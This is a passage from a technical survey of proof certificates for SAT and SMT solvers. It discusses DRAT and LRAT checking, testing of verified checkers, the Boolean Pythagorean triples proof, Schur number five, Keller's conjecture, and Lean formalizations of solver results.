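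In *Complete and Efficient DRAT Proof Checking*, Rebola-Pardo and Cruz-Filipe built a checker called rupee that can carry out these deletions or skip them. They ran it on 44 certificates that four solvers wrote for 11 formulas. When rupee skipped the deletions, it gave the same result as DRAT-trim on all 44. When it carried them out, its result matched on only 18, and it rejected the other 26.

None of the rejected certificates contained a RAT step. Extra clauses never invalidate a RUP step, so each certificate must have deleted a clause that a later step still needed. CaDiCaL's certificates had no such problem. Rebola-Pardo and Cruz-Filipe suspect that the problem comes from certificate-writing code that many other solvers took from the older solver MiniSat. Carrying out the deletions added almost nothing to rupee's running time, so speed alone doesn't seem to justify skipping them.

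The difference between the two versions of DRAT mainly causes trouble for solver developers. When DRAT-trim rejects a certificate, the fault may lie in the solver, the checker or this difference, and the checker gives no evidence of which. A developer may also have to avoid reusing a variable, because the checker might have kept old clauses that contain it. The LRAT procedure avoids the problem because it follows the hints from scratch for each line and has no list of forced literals to repair.

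### Attacks on verified checkers

Philipp ran 14,555 tests on the two verified LRAT checkers. About 3,200 of these used certificates that both should reject, such as refutations of satisfiable formulas and certificates with corrupted hints. Neither checker accepted any of them. The tests also revealed six differences in how the two programs read their input files, so Philipp defined a single grammar for both.

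Philipp separately tested five false certificates aimed at likely weak points. They included an empty file, an empty clause without hints, which lrat-check accepts, and a RAT step that misused its pivot. Another SAT solver confirmed that the formulas were satisfiable, and the verified checker rejected all five certificates. The tests mainly add evidence for the soundness theorem's assumptions, such as the correctness of the compiler.

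Philipp also introduced errors into the verified Rust programs, for example by swapping a comparison or deleting a statement. Verus rejected 396 of the 492 altered versions that compiled. Many of the remaining 96 were harmless, because 32 only made the program reject more and 25 affected code whose output a later step checks. But five changed the code that prints the verdict, where Philipp had already found the swapped exit calls.

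The results were worse for the bit-vector query parser, which has no correctness proof. Of 18 errors deliberately introduced into it, the original tests, written by AI agents, missed 15. Three of the missed errors could have led to a false "certified" result, including one that confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal". Philipp's 101 new tests catch all 18 errors.

Philipp knows of three bugs in the version of the program verifier Verus that checked the Rust programs. Each makes it possible to prove a false statement. The checkers don't use the affected features, and every certificate they accepted also passed a checker that doesn't depend on Verus.

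None of Szeider's damaged files or streams led to a theorem. The damaged files came from a six-piece refutation of the pigeonhole formula for ten pigeons and nine holes, and Lean stopped each time at the first step that used the damaged part. One fault replaced a snapshot with an earlier one from the same certificate. Every clause in the earlier snapshot was valid, but Lean rejected it because it didn't match the state at the end of the previous piece. Another fault cut a snapshot off in the middle of a line. Lean's parser accepted it, but the check caught the error.

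Szeider damaged streams by cutting the certificate short, inserting meaningless bytes, or stopping the program that was sending it. As a control, Szeider deleted the finished results for four of the six pieces without damaging any stream. Lean rebuilt only those four and produced the same theorem as before.

### How often ordinary answers are wrong

Fuzzing doesn't measure how likely an ordinary "unsatisfiable" answer is to be wrong, because it counts distinct faults and finds them with formulas chosen to provoke them. One such formula involves the size of a set's union with itself, which few users will ever ask z3 to compute.

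Competitions are closer to ordinary use than fuzzing is, and their results suggest that wrong answers are much rarer in practice. Brummayer and Järvisalo note that the organizers of two competitions for answer-set solvers found incorrect results from very few solvers, on very few problems, while fuzzing exposed many kinds of error. However, the slides for SAT Race (2010) report wrong results from three of the 28 solvers in the finals. This count can't be converted to an error rate without the number of answers each solver gave.

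The 2017 competition data contain no wrong "unsatisfiable" answers either, because Rebola-Pardo and Biere used only unsatisfiable formulas. Solvers answered "unsatisfiable" 2,085 times, and DRAT-trim rejected eight of the certificates and ran out of time on 220. The eight rejections point to faulty certificates or to the mismatch over deletions.

Szeider's import of the empty-hexagon computation is the largest of these records. CaDiCaL refuted 312,418 cases, and Lean's checker accepted every certificate. This is good evidence that CaDiCaL works reliably on this family of closely related formulas. It is weak evidence about other solvers, and weaker still about SMT solvers, whose preprocessing and theory reasoning have no counterpart in these certificates.

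## The Boolean Pythagorean triples proof

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three positive integers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. In the 1980s the mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether every positive integer can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016 Heule, Kullmann and Marek showed in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825. The answer to Graham's question is therefore no, because a colouring of all positive integers would also colour the first 7,825.

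The certificate was almost 200 TB. UT Austin's *Marijn Heule Uses Texas' Stampede Supercomputer to Crack 200-Terabyte Math Proof* (2016), a repost of a news report from *Nature*, compares this size to that of all the digitized text in the US Library of Congress. The previous record was probably 13 GB.

### From colours to clauses

The question belongs to Ramsey theory, which studies patterns that must appear in any large enough set. In *Everything's Bigger in Texas "The Largest Math Proof Ever"*, Heule illustrates this with the simpler equation a + b = c. Suppose 1 is red. Then 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, and 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4. Since 1 + 3 = 4, 3 must be blue. Now 5 can't be red because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue because 2 + 3 = 5. So every red-blue colouring of the numbers 1 to 5 contains a solution in a single colour.

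Pythagorean triples are much rarer than sums, so a contradiction takes far longer to appear. *Pythagorean pairs in boxes of prime powers* (2026) recounts that Cooper and Overstreet had already used a SAT solver to colour the numbers up to 7,664. According to *The Science of Brute Force*, a 2017 article by Heule and Kullmann, earlier work had led to a conjecture that there is no limit to how far such a colouring can extend.

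The encoding has one variable per number, with true for red and false for blue. Each triple gives two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5 they are

(x₃ ∨ x₄ ∨ x₅) ∧ (¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄ ∨ ¬x₅).

Each triple gives two clauses, one that fails if all three numbers are blue and one that fails if all three are red. For the triple 3, 4, 5, if the solver makes 3 and 5 blue, unit propagation makes 4 red. There are 9,472 triples among the numbers up to 7,825, so the formula has 18,944 clauses. Only 6,494 of the numbers occur in a triple, and the others can have either colour. The program that writes the formula is 19 lines of C.

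Finding a valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 takes about a minute of computing, and anyone can check it in a second. One solution that Heule and colleagues found leaves 1,567 of the relevant numbers free to take either colour, so it represents 2¹⁵⁶⁷ colourings. Including 7,825 adds only seven triples, but no valid colouring then exists, and proving that took years of processor time.

### Simplifying the formula

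A triple can be removed before the search starts if one of its numbers occurs in no other triple. Suppose the solver finds a colouring that works for all the other triples. If the removed triple has a single colour, changing the colour of that number fixes it without affecting the others. Removing a triple may leave another number in only one triple, so the simplification repeats until no such number is left. It removed 2,136 triples and left 14,672 clauses with 3,745 variables. For the impossibility result, these removals are ordinary deletions, which the certificate doesn't have to justify.

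Heule and colleagues then used the problem's only symmetry, the interchangeability of red and blue, to fix one number's colour. They made 2,520 red because it appears in the most triples. The formula doesn't imply the clause this adds, so the certificate has to justify it. They call this tricky in DRAT, probably because a colouring where 2,520 is blue has to be repaired by swapping the colours of all the numbers at once, while a single RAT step flips only one variable.

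Heule, Kullmann and Marek decided against variable elimination, a standard simplification. Their method for splitting the problem relied on every clause having exactly three literals, and variable elimination would have produced clauses of other lengths.

### Cube-and-conquer

A CDCL solver bases its guesses mostly on recent conflicts, which works well when the formula has a short refutation. A very hard formula has none until it is split. A look-ahead solver instead sets a literal to true, runs unit propagation and measures how much simpler the whole formula becomes. This is slow, but it finds good places to split the formula. Cube-and-conquer uses look-ahead to split the formula until the pieces have short refutations, then gives the pieces to a CDCL solver.

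*The Science of Brute Force* shows the effect of good splitting on the equation a + b = c, this time with a and b different. The numbers from 1 to 9 have 512 colourings. Take the case where 1 and 3 are both blue:

1. Because 1 + 2 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4, both 2 and 4 must be red.
2. Because 2 + 4 = 6, 6 must be blue.
3. Because 1 + 6 = 7 and 3 + 6 = 9, both 7 and 9 must be red.
4. But 2 + 7 = 9, and all three are red.

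Two guesses have ruled out 128 colourings. With well-chosen guesses, six such cases rule out all 512.

#### Choosing where to split

In the Pythagorean formula, setting a literal turns some three-literal clauses into two-literal ones. The look-ahead solver gives each new clause (y ∨ z) the weight h(¬y) · h(¬z), where h(l) estimates how strongly the formula favors l being true. A clause whose literals are likely to become false gets a high weight, because once one is false, the other must be true.

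The solver starts with h = 1 for every literal and refines the estimates in four rounds. In each round, the new value of h(x) is

Σ h(¬y) · h(¬z) / μ² + 25 · Σ h(¬y) / μ.

The first sum runs over the clauses (x ∨ y ∨ z), the second over the clauses (x ∨ y), and μ is the average of h over all literals. The solver clamps each result to the range [8, 550].

Let H(x) be the total weight of the new clauses after setting x to true. The solver splits on the variable with the largest product H(x) · H(¬x). This favours variables that simplify both halves of the problem. For example, weights of 10 and 10 give 100, while 19 and 1 give 19.

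Heule and colleagues found the constants 25, 8 and 550 by manual tuning. They estimated that the whole computation would take 300,000 CPU hours with the solver's default method. The tuned version took about 35,000. They offer no theory for these values, but the proof doesn't depend on one, because a bad choice can only make the search slower.

#### Two rounds of splitting

The solver stopped splitting a branch when its formula had about 3,000 two-literal clauses. This produced exactly one million cubes in about 1,000 seconds on one core. Some guesses simplify the formula much more than others, so the cubes range from 12 to 49 literals.

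Each large cube was still too hard to solve efficiently, so the look-ahead solver split it again, producing billions of smaller cubes in total. For each large cube, one CDCL solver then worked through all the smaller cubes, keeping useful clauses it had learned. The large cubes were independent, so 800 cores could work on them in parallel.

Splitting took 21,900 CPU hours and solving took 13,200. The computation finished in about two days. On five randomly chosen large cubes, CDCL alone took between 1.1 and 6 times as long as splitting and solving together.

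### Putting the certificate together

The full certificate has three parts. The first justifies the simplifications, the second refutes each cube, and the third shows that the cubes cover every case.

A clause that the solver learns inside a cube may hold only there, so the certificate that combines the refutations must include the cube's negation in each such clause. If the cube is x ∧ y and the solver learns z, the certificate adds (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ z). When the solver derives the empty clause for this cube, the certificate adds (¬x ∨ ¬y), the negation of the cube. After a million refutations, the certificate has added the negation of every cube, and its last part shows that these clauses cannot all be true.

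Heule and colleagues generated and checked all one million cube refutations with DRAT-trim, which took about 16,000 CPU hours. The compressed certificate was still 14 TB, too large to share, so they published the cubes instead. Cubes from the same split form a tree, so they can be stored with one literal each, and the archive came to 68 GB.

The archive works as a set of instructions for rebuilding the certificate. A user has to run the CDCL solver on the cubes again, which takes about 13,000 CPU hours, before checking can start. But the user doesn't have to repeat the computationally intensive splitting. The user also doesn't have to trust the archive, because the checker tests the rebuilt certificate.

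### Verification in Coq

In 2016 the result still depended on the unverified DRAT-trim and on informal arguments about the encoding and the split. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016), in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, rebuilt the certificates and checked them with a program extracted from the proof assistant Coq. They used GRIT, a forerunner of LRAT with hints but no RAT steps.

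| Step | CPU time | Data produced |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the refutations | 508 days | 175 TB |
| Add hints with a modified DRAT-trim | 871 days | 389 TB |
| Check the million cubes | 2,608 days | – |
| Check that the cubes cover every case | 12 minutes | – |

The verified checker never used more than 67 MB of memory because it read each certificate a little at a time. This work proved that the formulas were unsatisfiable but did not prove that they expressed the original problem.

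The same three researchers removed that assumption in *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem*. They began by stating the problem in Coq, without any clauses. A colouring C is a function from positive integers to true or false, and it is a solution if, for all a, b and c with a² + b² = c²,

C(a) ≠ C(b) or C(a) ≠ C(c) or C(b) ≠ C(c).

They then proved four things in Coq:

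- If the formula for some limit is unsatisfiable, no colouring of the positive integers is a solution.
- Removing a triple is safe if one of its numbers occurs in no other triple.
- Fixing the colour of one number is safe, because anyone can swap the two colours throughout a solution.
- If the formula is unsatisfiable together with each cube, and the cubes cover every assignment, the formula itself is unsatisfiable.

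The checker didn't need RAT because the symmetry step was proved as a theorem. Programs extracted from Coq also generated the formulas, which matched those from 2016 except for the numbering of variables and clauses. The whole development has 1,946 lines. Graham's question was reduced to 1,000,001 formulas, one for each cube and one for the cover, and the extracted checker confirmed that all of them were unsatisfiable.

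The result is not quite a Coq theorem. Checking a million certificates inside Coq would have taken too much time and memory, so the user must trust Coq's translation of proofs into OCaml programs. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues also note that no proof covers the script that ran the checker on every cube, so Coq would not have detected a skipped cube. These gaps seem small compared with those the work closed. The work found no flaw in the original proof, and Heule counts three formally verified checkers that have validated the certificate, two of them from independent groups.

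### The missing archive

In August 2026 the project's web page was still online, but Szeider found that its link to the 68 GB archive no longer worked. The Coq project depends on the same archive. Its scripts download nearly 70 GB from the original site, according to a warning on the University of Southern Denmark's page *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem*, so without another copy they presumably fail too.

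This doesn't weaken the checks people have already made, but it makes new ones take more computing time. At the 2016 speeds, rebuilding and checking the certificate from the archive takes about 29,000 CPU hours. Someone without the archive also has to split the problem again, which brings the total to about 51,000. Now that the download is gone, anyone who didn't save a copy has to repeat the search to check the result.

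A sceptic could still repeat the whole computation, starting with the 19-line encoder. Streaming the certificates to a checker would avoid storing hundreds of terabytes. A fresh run would in one respect be better evidence than a recheck, because it would use a different solver and a different split of the problem.

### A proof that nobody can read

A good proof usually shows why a statement is true, and other mathematicians can reuse its ideas. Nobody can read this 200 TB proof, and reading a sample wouldn't help, since each line only adds or removes a clause. Heule and colleagues call such proofs, from a human point of view, "a giant heap of random information". Kullmann told *Nature* that the solution gives no underlying reason for the impossibility and leaves open whether the number 7,825 means anything. More recently, Brumfiel (2026) asked in an NPR report whether anyone will ever understand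 a proof that an AI system found.

The nearest thing to a reason comes from the colourings up to 7,824. Once 2,520 is red, 2,304 numbers have the same colour in every valid colouring. Among them, 5,180 and 5,865 are always red, and

5180² + 5865² = 7825²,

so 7,825 would have to be blue. But 625 and 7,800 are always blue, and

625² + 7800² = 7825²,

so it would also have to be red. This explains the last step nicely. It doesn't explain why 5,180 has to be red, and proving that takes another refutation, which may be just as unreadable.

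The certificate also doesn't help answer whether every three-colouring must contain a one-colour triple. Heule and Kullmann found a three-colouring of the first 10 million numbers that avoids such triples, and *Pythagorean triples in level sets of completely multiplicative functions* (2026) lists the three-colour problem as unsolved. Ordinary mathematics has proved a partial result, that for any finite number of colours, some triple has its two smaller members in the same colour. No certificate for a single formula could establish that for every number of colours.

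Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, class this proof as brute-force search, which they say can settle only statements of low logical complexity. A finite search could confirm that the colouring becomes impossible at some limit. If a colouring of all positive integers had existed, the solver would have returned "satisfiable" for 7,825 and every later limit anyone tried, and the question would have stayed open.

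#### Facts without understanding

Heule's main reply is that a fact can be worth having without an explanation. If a solver can prove that one of two designs for a critical system is safe, an engineer should choose that design, even if nobody knows why it is safe. *The Science of Brute Force* adds that the size of a proof hardly affects confidence in it, because highly trusted programs can check it.

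The example is convincing for engineering, but it offers less to a mathematician who hoped to learn something about squares. It does show that learning nothing from the certificate is not a reason to doubt the answer, though the two complaints are easy to confuse.

Heule and Kullmann also argue that a huge proof can be a starting point for understanding, since researchers can study its structure and see which clauses it uses. They concede that this gives limited insight in Ramsey theory, where a refutation typically needs a large part of the formula.

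#### Whether a short proof exists

The other reply to critics is that a short proof may not exist. Heule calls it a "stubborn assumption" that every automatically solved problem has a compact proof, and suggests that the shortest proof of this result may be longer than a terabyte. Some formulas are known to have only long proofs in certain proof systems, such as the pigeonhole formulas in resolution, but Heule offers no such lower bound for this formula.

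In 2016, Heule and colleagues conjectured that a limit exists for any number of colours, and considered it possible that each case can be proved only in the way they had used. If those proofs grew fast enough, the general statement might be true but unprovable from the usual axioms of mathematics.

A year later, *The Science of Brute Force* distinguished between the claim that some limit exists and the claim that the limit is 7,825. Heule and Kullmann thought someone might find a short proof that a limit exists, but probably not one that the limit is 7,825.

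In September 2026, Wesley (2026), in *An elementary proof of the 2-regularity of Pythagorean triples*, proved in seven pages that every two-colouring of the positive integers contains a one-colour Pythagorean triple, without long computation or difficult analysis. *A new proof of two-color partition regularity of Pythagorean triples* (2026) proves the same theorem by a different method. The critics were right to expect a readable proof for Graham's original question, although it took ten years to find.

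The theorem implies, by a standard argument, that the colouring must fail at some finite limit, but it doesn't give the size of that limit, so finding the exact value, 7,825, still requires the computation. The new proofs confirm that the limit exists without relying on any solver, encoding or checker, which no certificate could do.

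## Later large results, and whether the formula says what was meant

When a checker accepts a certificate, the user knows that one particular formula is unsatisfiable. No certificate can show that the formula states the question the user had in mind, because neither the formula nor the certificate contains that question.

To prove a conjecture with a SAT solver, mathematicians usually encode its negation and have the solver refute it. *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) explains that a reader must then trust the encoding, the program that implements it and the checker. A machine-checked proof can show that the checker is correct, but according to the paper, it is impossible to formally guarantee that the encoding is.

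Encoding mistakes, like solver bugs, are easier to notice when the answer is "satisfiable" than when it is "unsatisfiable". A missing constraint may let the solver return an assignment that is clearly not a real counterexample. But an extra constraint can exclude the real counterexamples, and the solver then produces a valid certificate of unsatisfiability that seems to support a false conclusion.

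### A valid proof of the wrong problem

Philipp found such a case with Sundance, the SMT solver that Shah and colleagues built. The input script asserts x = 1 inside a temporary scope, closes the scope and then asserts x = 2. In SMT-LIB, closing a scope discards its assertions, so only x = 2 remains and the correct answer is "satisfiable". Sundance ignored the scoping commands, `push` and `pop`, and refuted "x = 1 and x = 2" instead. Philipp's verified LRAT checker correctly accepted the proof, since x can't have both values. Sundance's maintainers plan to fix the fault, which also affects two other commands.

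Philipp's SMT checkers would catch this mistake, because they read the original script themselves, including its scopes. But two programs that read the same text may read it differently. In Philipp's system, one program confirms that a query matches what the program verifier Verus intended, and another checks the certificate for that query. A reviewer found a specially written symbol that the two programs split up differently, so a false query passed both checks. The first program had reported full success on its own tests. Philipp then made both programs split text by the same rules and found no further disagreement on two million generated inputs.

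The known bugs in Verus occur even earlier, in the translation from program to query. They cause Verus to translate a program with a false claim into a query that really is unsatisfiable, so z3 answers correctly and the certificate passes.

### Schur number five

The Schur number S(k) is the largest n for which the numbers from 1 to n can be coloured with k colours so that no solution of a + b = c has a, b and c all the same colour. The first four values are 1, 4, 13 and 44. Heule (2017), in *Schur Number Five*, proved that the fifth is 160. A suitable colouring of the numbers up to 160 had been known since 1994, so the new result was that five colours aren't enough for the numbers up to 161.

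Solving took just over 14 CPU years. The certificate takes up 2.18 petabytes as compressed LRAT, and is about ten times as large as the one for the Pythagorean triples when both are in the same format. Producing the LRAT files took 20.5 CPU years, and a checker verified in ACL2 took another 15.6 to accept them.

The formula has one variable for each combination of number and colour. Its clauses give every number a colour and forbid any solution of a + b = c from having a single colour. The five colours are interchangeable, so without further clauses the solver would explore 120 versions of each case. Heule removed this symmetry with extra clauses. For example, they give 1 the first colour and 2 the second, since the two must differ because 1 + 1 = 2. The rules for the other three colours are more complicated, and a mistake there could have excluded a real colouring. Heule therefore wrote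 a separate 35 MB certificate showing that the extra clauses do not make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

To guard against misreading, the ACL2 checker also printed each formula as it had understood it, and a standard file-comparison tool confirmed that this matched the original. The only part without a machine-checked proof was the program that writes the first formula, which Heule left unverified because it needs only about a dozen lines of simple C.

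A reader can inspect a dozen lines in a few minutes, which is probably better protection here than testing. Suppose the program let sums wrap around after 161, so that 100 + 100 came to 38 instead of 200. The formula would contain every correct clause and some extra ones. It would still be unsatisfiable and its certificate would be valid, but the certificate would rule out only colourings that also avoid the wrapped sums. Heule notes that this stricter rule gives the same number as the ordinary rule in every known case, so a program with this bug would pass a test on all four smaller Schur numbers.

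### Keller's conjecture in dimension seven

Keller conjectured in 1930 that if unit cubes fill n-dimensional space without gaps or overlaps, two of them must share a complete face. In the plane, for instance, the columns of a square grid can slide up and down, but neighbouring squares within a column still share an edge. By 2002, mathematicians had proved the conjecture up to dimension six and found counterexamples in dimension eight and above. Brakensiek, Heule and colleagues (2019) proved the remaining case, dimension seven, in *The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture*.

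Getting from the question to the formula takes many more steps here than for Schur numbers. Earlier work had shown that it is enough to consider tilings that repeat every two units in each direction, with every cube's coordinates multiples of 1/s for a suitable whole number s. Each repeating block contains 2⁷ = 128 cubes. On a loop of length 2, two unit intervals must start exactly 1 apart to avoid overlapping. Two cubes therefore do not overlap if they are exactly 1 apart in some coordinate, and they do not share a face either if they also differ in at least one other coordinate.

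The Keller graph has a vertex for every possible position and an edge between any two positions that meet both conditions. A counterexample is a clique of size 128, meaning 128 vertices all joined to one another. For s = 3, the formula that describes such a clique has 39,424 variables and 200,320 clauses.

The case s = 3 settles the conjecture for anyone who accepts a reduction from 2017. Brakensiek and colleagues also refuted the cases s = 4 and s = 6, so that readers could rely on earlier reductions instead. The argument behind s = 6 is much simpler than the one behind s = 4.

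Part of the symmetry breaking also rests on a written proof. In any clique of size 128, exactly 64 vertices have a first coordinate in the lower half of the range. If no two of these 64 differed in only one of the remaining coordinates, removing their first coordinates would give a counterexample in dimension six. The conjecture holds in dimension six, so such a pair exists. The symmetries of the graph then make it possible to assume that this pair is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (s, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). A similar argument partly fixes a third vertex.

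Brakensiek and colleagues consider these steps very hard, and perhaps impossible, to express in a propositional certificate. They checked the later symmetry-breaking clauses mechanically, and a verified checker accepted the refutations. So in 2019 a reader still had to trust several pages of ordinary mathematics as well as the encoding. Szeider reports that Gallicchio and colleagues formalized the result in Lean in 2026.

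### The empty hexagon

In 2024 Heule and Scheucher used a SAT solver to prove that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. The points can have any real coordinates, so someone has to reduce infinitely many arrangements to finitely many cases before a solver can help. A mistake in that reduction would be far harder to spot than one in a short C program.

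Subercaseaux and colleagues formalized the argument in Lean the same year. They solved the cases again, passed each certificate to the verified checker cake_lpr without storing it, and recorded the checker's verdicts in Lean as an axiom.

In 2026 Szeider solved the cases again, starting from the formula that their encoder produces for 30 points. This run streamed 174 TB of certificates into Lean, which accepted all 312,418 cases. But Szeider doesn't claim the combined theorem that the formula is unsatisfiable.

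The run used the early version of lrat-catcher that gave every certificate source the same name. The run's axioms together imply that a single stream of certificate lines refutes every case, starting from its first line each time. No stream can do this, so the axioms are contradictory, and Lean can prove anything from contradictory axioms. Szeider would have to solve all the cases again to use the corrected version.

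The successful checks are still strong evidence that the formula is unsatisfiable. But Szeider relied on the 2024 encoding without a proof connecting it to these checks, so the run adds no new evidence that the formula correctly encodes the intended problem.

### Writing the encoder inside the proof assistant

Szeider's five other case studies close the gap between formula and question inside Lean. The simplest is the Ramsey number R(4,4) = 18. Draw a line between every two of n points and colour each line red or blue. R(4,4) is the smallest n for which every colouring has four points whose six connecting lines all have the same colour. Greenwood and Gleason found the value in 1955, so the example tests the method rather than the mathematics. It takes four steps:

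1. State the theorem in Lean. It says that every colouring for 18 points contains four points of this kind, and that some colouring for 17 points doesn't. The statement doesn't mention variables, clauses or solvers.
2. Write the encoder as a Lean function. Eighteen points have 153 connecting lines, and the natural encoding has a variable for each, true for red and false for blue. Every four points give two clauses, one that fails if all six lines are red and one that fails if all six are blue. That makes 6,120 clauses.
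3. Prove in Lean that if the formula is unsatisfiable, the statement about 18 points is true. If some colouring had no four points of this kind, its colours would give every clause a true literal, and the formula would be satisfiable.
4. Solve the formula and import the certificates. The solver refuted 1,024 cases and produced 85.5 GB of certificates. For 17 points, Lean checks an explicit colouring.

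The imported theorem must be about the exact formula in step 3. For R(4,4), the theorem refers directly to the encoder's output, so a mix-up between files can't attach the refutation to the wrong formula.

Step 3 means the user no longer has to trust the encoder. Suppose the encoder forbade three points joined by lines of one colour, instead of four. Every colouring of six or more points contains such a triangle, so the formula for 18 points would be unsatisfiable. The solver would refute it, and any checker would accept the certificate. But the proof in step 3 would fail, because a colouring with no four points joined by lines of one colour can still contain a one-colour triangle, which would violate a clause.

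The proof is needed in only one direction. If the encoder left out some clauses, step 3 would still succeed, but the formula might then be satisfiable, in which case there would be no certificate to import.

| Theorem in Lean | Cases refuted | Certificates | Solving time (CPU hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(4,4) = 18 | 1,024 | 85.5 GB | 6.5 |
| Queens on a 19 × 19 board: 11 placements | 262,144 | 566 GB | 34 |
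| Keller graph for s = 3: no clique of size 128 | 21,557 | 773 GB | 51 |
| w(2; 3, 17) = 279 | 770,893 | 2.78 TB | 224 |
| w(2; 3, 18) = 312 | 909,558 | 25.9 TB | 4,045 |

The last two rows are for van der Waerden numbers. The number w(2; 3, k) is the smallest n for which every red-blue colouring of the numbers 1 to n contains three equally spaced red numbers or k equally spaced blue ones. Ahmed had computed both values in 2010, and the second took 13.6 CPU years. Szeider confirmed them and used Ahmed's colourings to show that no smaller n works. In the larger computation, 19 cases exceeded a 24-hour limit, and Szeider split each into 256 smaller ones.

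For the Keller graph, step 3 had to include the symmetry argument that Brakensiek and colleagues made on paper. Szeider proved a general version for dimension five and above in about 2,000 lines of Lean. The proof goes up one dimension at a time, starting from small imported refutations in dimensions four, five and six.

#### A wrong count for the queens

The queens problem is to count the essentially different ways to place as few queens as possible on a chessboard so that they attack or occupy every square. For the 16 × 16 board, the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences listed 43 ways. Rostami and Bright used a SAT solver in 2025 and found 371. Szeider's theorem confirms 371, though the encyclopedia still listed 43 in August 2026.

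An incomplete list of solutions looks just like a complete one. Szeider checks for missing solutions by adding blocking clauses to the formula that exclude the listed placements and their rotations and reflections. If the resulting formula is unsatisfiable, the list is complete. Separate theorems show that no two listed placements are rotations or reflections of each other, so the count isn't too high either.

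The files given to the solver omit a few always-true clauses that the encoder produces. Szeider therefore proves in Lean that every clause in each file comes either from the encoder or from a listed placement. This is enough because if the clauses in a file are unsatisfiable, adding the omitted ones can't make the formula satisfiable.

#### Proving the theorem again without the formula

If the refutation is short enough, researchers can avoid trusting the encoding by proving the theorem a second time. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, studies methods that combine voters' rankings of several options into one ranking. The main theorem concerns methods that treat all voters equally and that put one option above another whenever every voter does. If there are at least four options, such a method sometimes lets a voter get a result closer to their true ranking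 by reporting a false one. (The theorem also has conditions on the number of voters.)

A SAT solver proved two small cases, and an inductive argument extended them to the general theorem. One of the small cases also has a human-readable proof, but it is more than 20 pages long and covers about 200 combinations of votes. Lederer and a collaborator therefore proved the whole theorem in Isabelle, starting from the definitions of the voting conditions. Readers who trust Isabelle don't have to examine the SAT encoding or any other intermediate step. This approach doesn't scale from a 20-page proof to a petabyte of clauses.

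### Results that keep trusted steps

Many recent results have certificates, but the reader must still trust some of the clauses. *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (Bright, Keita and Stevens, 2025) is an example. A Latin square of order ten is a 10 × 10 grid in which each of ten symbols appears once in every row and column. Two such squares are orthogonal if overlaying them gives every ordered pair of symbols exactly once. Bright and colleagues listed all orthogonal pairs that also satisfy two algebraic relations.

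As in the queens problem, the solver had to find every solution. Each time it found one, a small program attached to the solver added a blocking clause to exclude it, and the search continued until no solutions remained. No sound proof rule can justify all these clauses, because together they turn a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one. The certificate therefore marks each as a "trusted addition", and a modified DRAT-trim accepts them without checking them. The two largest certificates were 3.6 and 1.6 GiB, and checking them took 3.2 and 0.9 hours.

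The check shows that the formula and the blocking clauses together are unsatisfiable, but not that each blocking clause excludes only the solution it was written for. A correct blocking clause has 162 literals, and if a bug left some out, the clause could also exclude solutions that the solver hadn't found yet. Those solutions would never appear in the list, and the checker would still accept the certificate. Generating the blocking clauses again from the finished list would remove this risk. Rostami and Bright's original queens computation had also used trusted clauses from the solver, and Szeider repeated it without them in much the same way.

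There is good evidence for the Latin squares result from outside the certificate. The solver found 26,224 solutions, which represent 91 essentially different pairs. Delisle and Myrvold had obtained the same 91 around 2010 with independent search programs. One intermediate count was exactly half the number Delisle had published, but when Bright and colleagues asked about it, the published number turned out to be a misprint. The solver ruled out one type of solution in about two seconds, which had taken Delisle 23 days. This suggested that a short argument might exist, and Bright and colleagues then found one by hand.

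Agreement between independent programs does not guarantee that a result is correct. Bright and colleagues mention two earlier searches that missed solutions despite being independently repeated.

*The Small Davenport Constant of the Heisenberg Group of Order 343* (Volkmann, 2026) relies much more on trusted clauses. The paper determines how long a list of elements from a group of 343 matrices can be if no selection from the list, multiplied in any order, gives the identity. The answer is 18. Written arguments and exhaustive enumerations left thirty cases for a SAT solver.

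The formulas for these cases state only part of the condition. They start with clauses, called cuts, that exclude combinations already known to contain a forbidden selection. When the solver finds a list that satisfies the current formula, another program searches it for a forbidden selection and adds a cut. This continues until the formula is unsatisfiable. There were 9,920,815 cuts at the start, and the search added 27,207 more.

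LRAT certificates cover the thirty final refutations. For the cuts, readers have to rely on a separately written checking program, which has no correctness proof, and on the written argument that connects the cuts to the group. Volkmann calls this trust boundary "narrow and explicit". It is explicit, but "narrow" is doubtful because nearly ten million clauses depend on the program and the argument.

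### What a person still has to read

In Szeider's approach, mistakes in the encoder, the solver or the certificates can't lead to a false theorem, as long as Lean and its compiler work correctly. But the theorem may still differ from what its author meant, and someone has to read the statement to check.

For R(4,4), this means reading a few definitions. The two halves of the theorem also protect against some errors in them. If a faulty definition counted every colouring as containing four matching points, the part about 18 points would be trivially true, but the part about 17 points would be false, and Lean would reject its proof. The Keller theorem is only a claim that something doesn't exist, so it lacks this protection. If the definition of the graph left out all the edges, there would be no clique of size 128, and the theorem would be true but prove nothing about the intended graph.

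Szeider's Keller theorem also isn't stated in terms of cubes or tilings, so deriving Keller's conjecture from it requires the reduction from tilings to cliques. Clune formalized that reduction in 2023, but in an older version of Lean, and Szeider didn't include it.

A standard that supplies the definitions may also contain errors. Philipp found two in the SMT-LIB standard. A misplaced parenthesis makes the definition of one remainder operation impossible to parse. In the definition of the conversion from bit-vectors to floating-point numbers, the bit positions, taken literally, give results that differ from z3's on 12,867 inputs. Philipp had to decide what the standard was meant to say, and based the specifications on that.

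## Certificates in competitions and working tools

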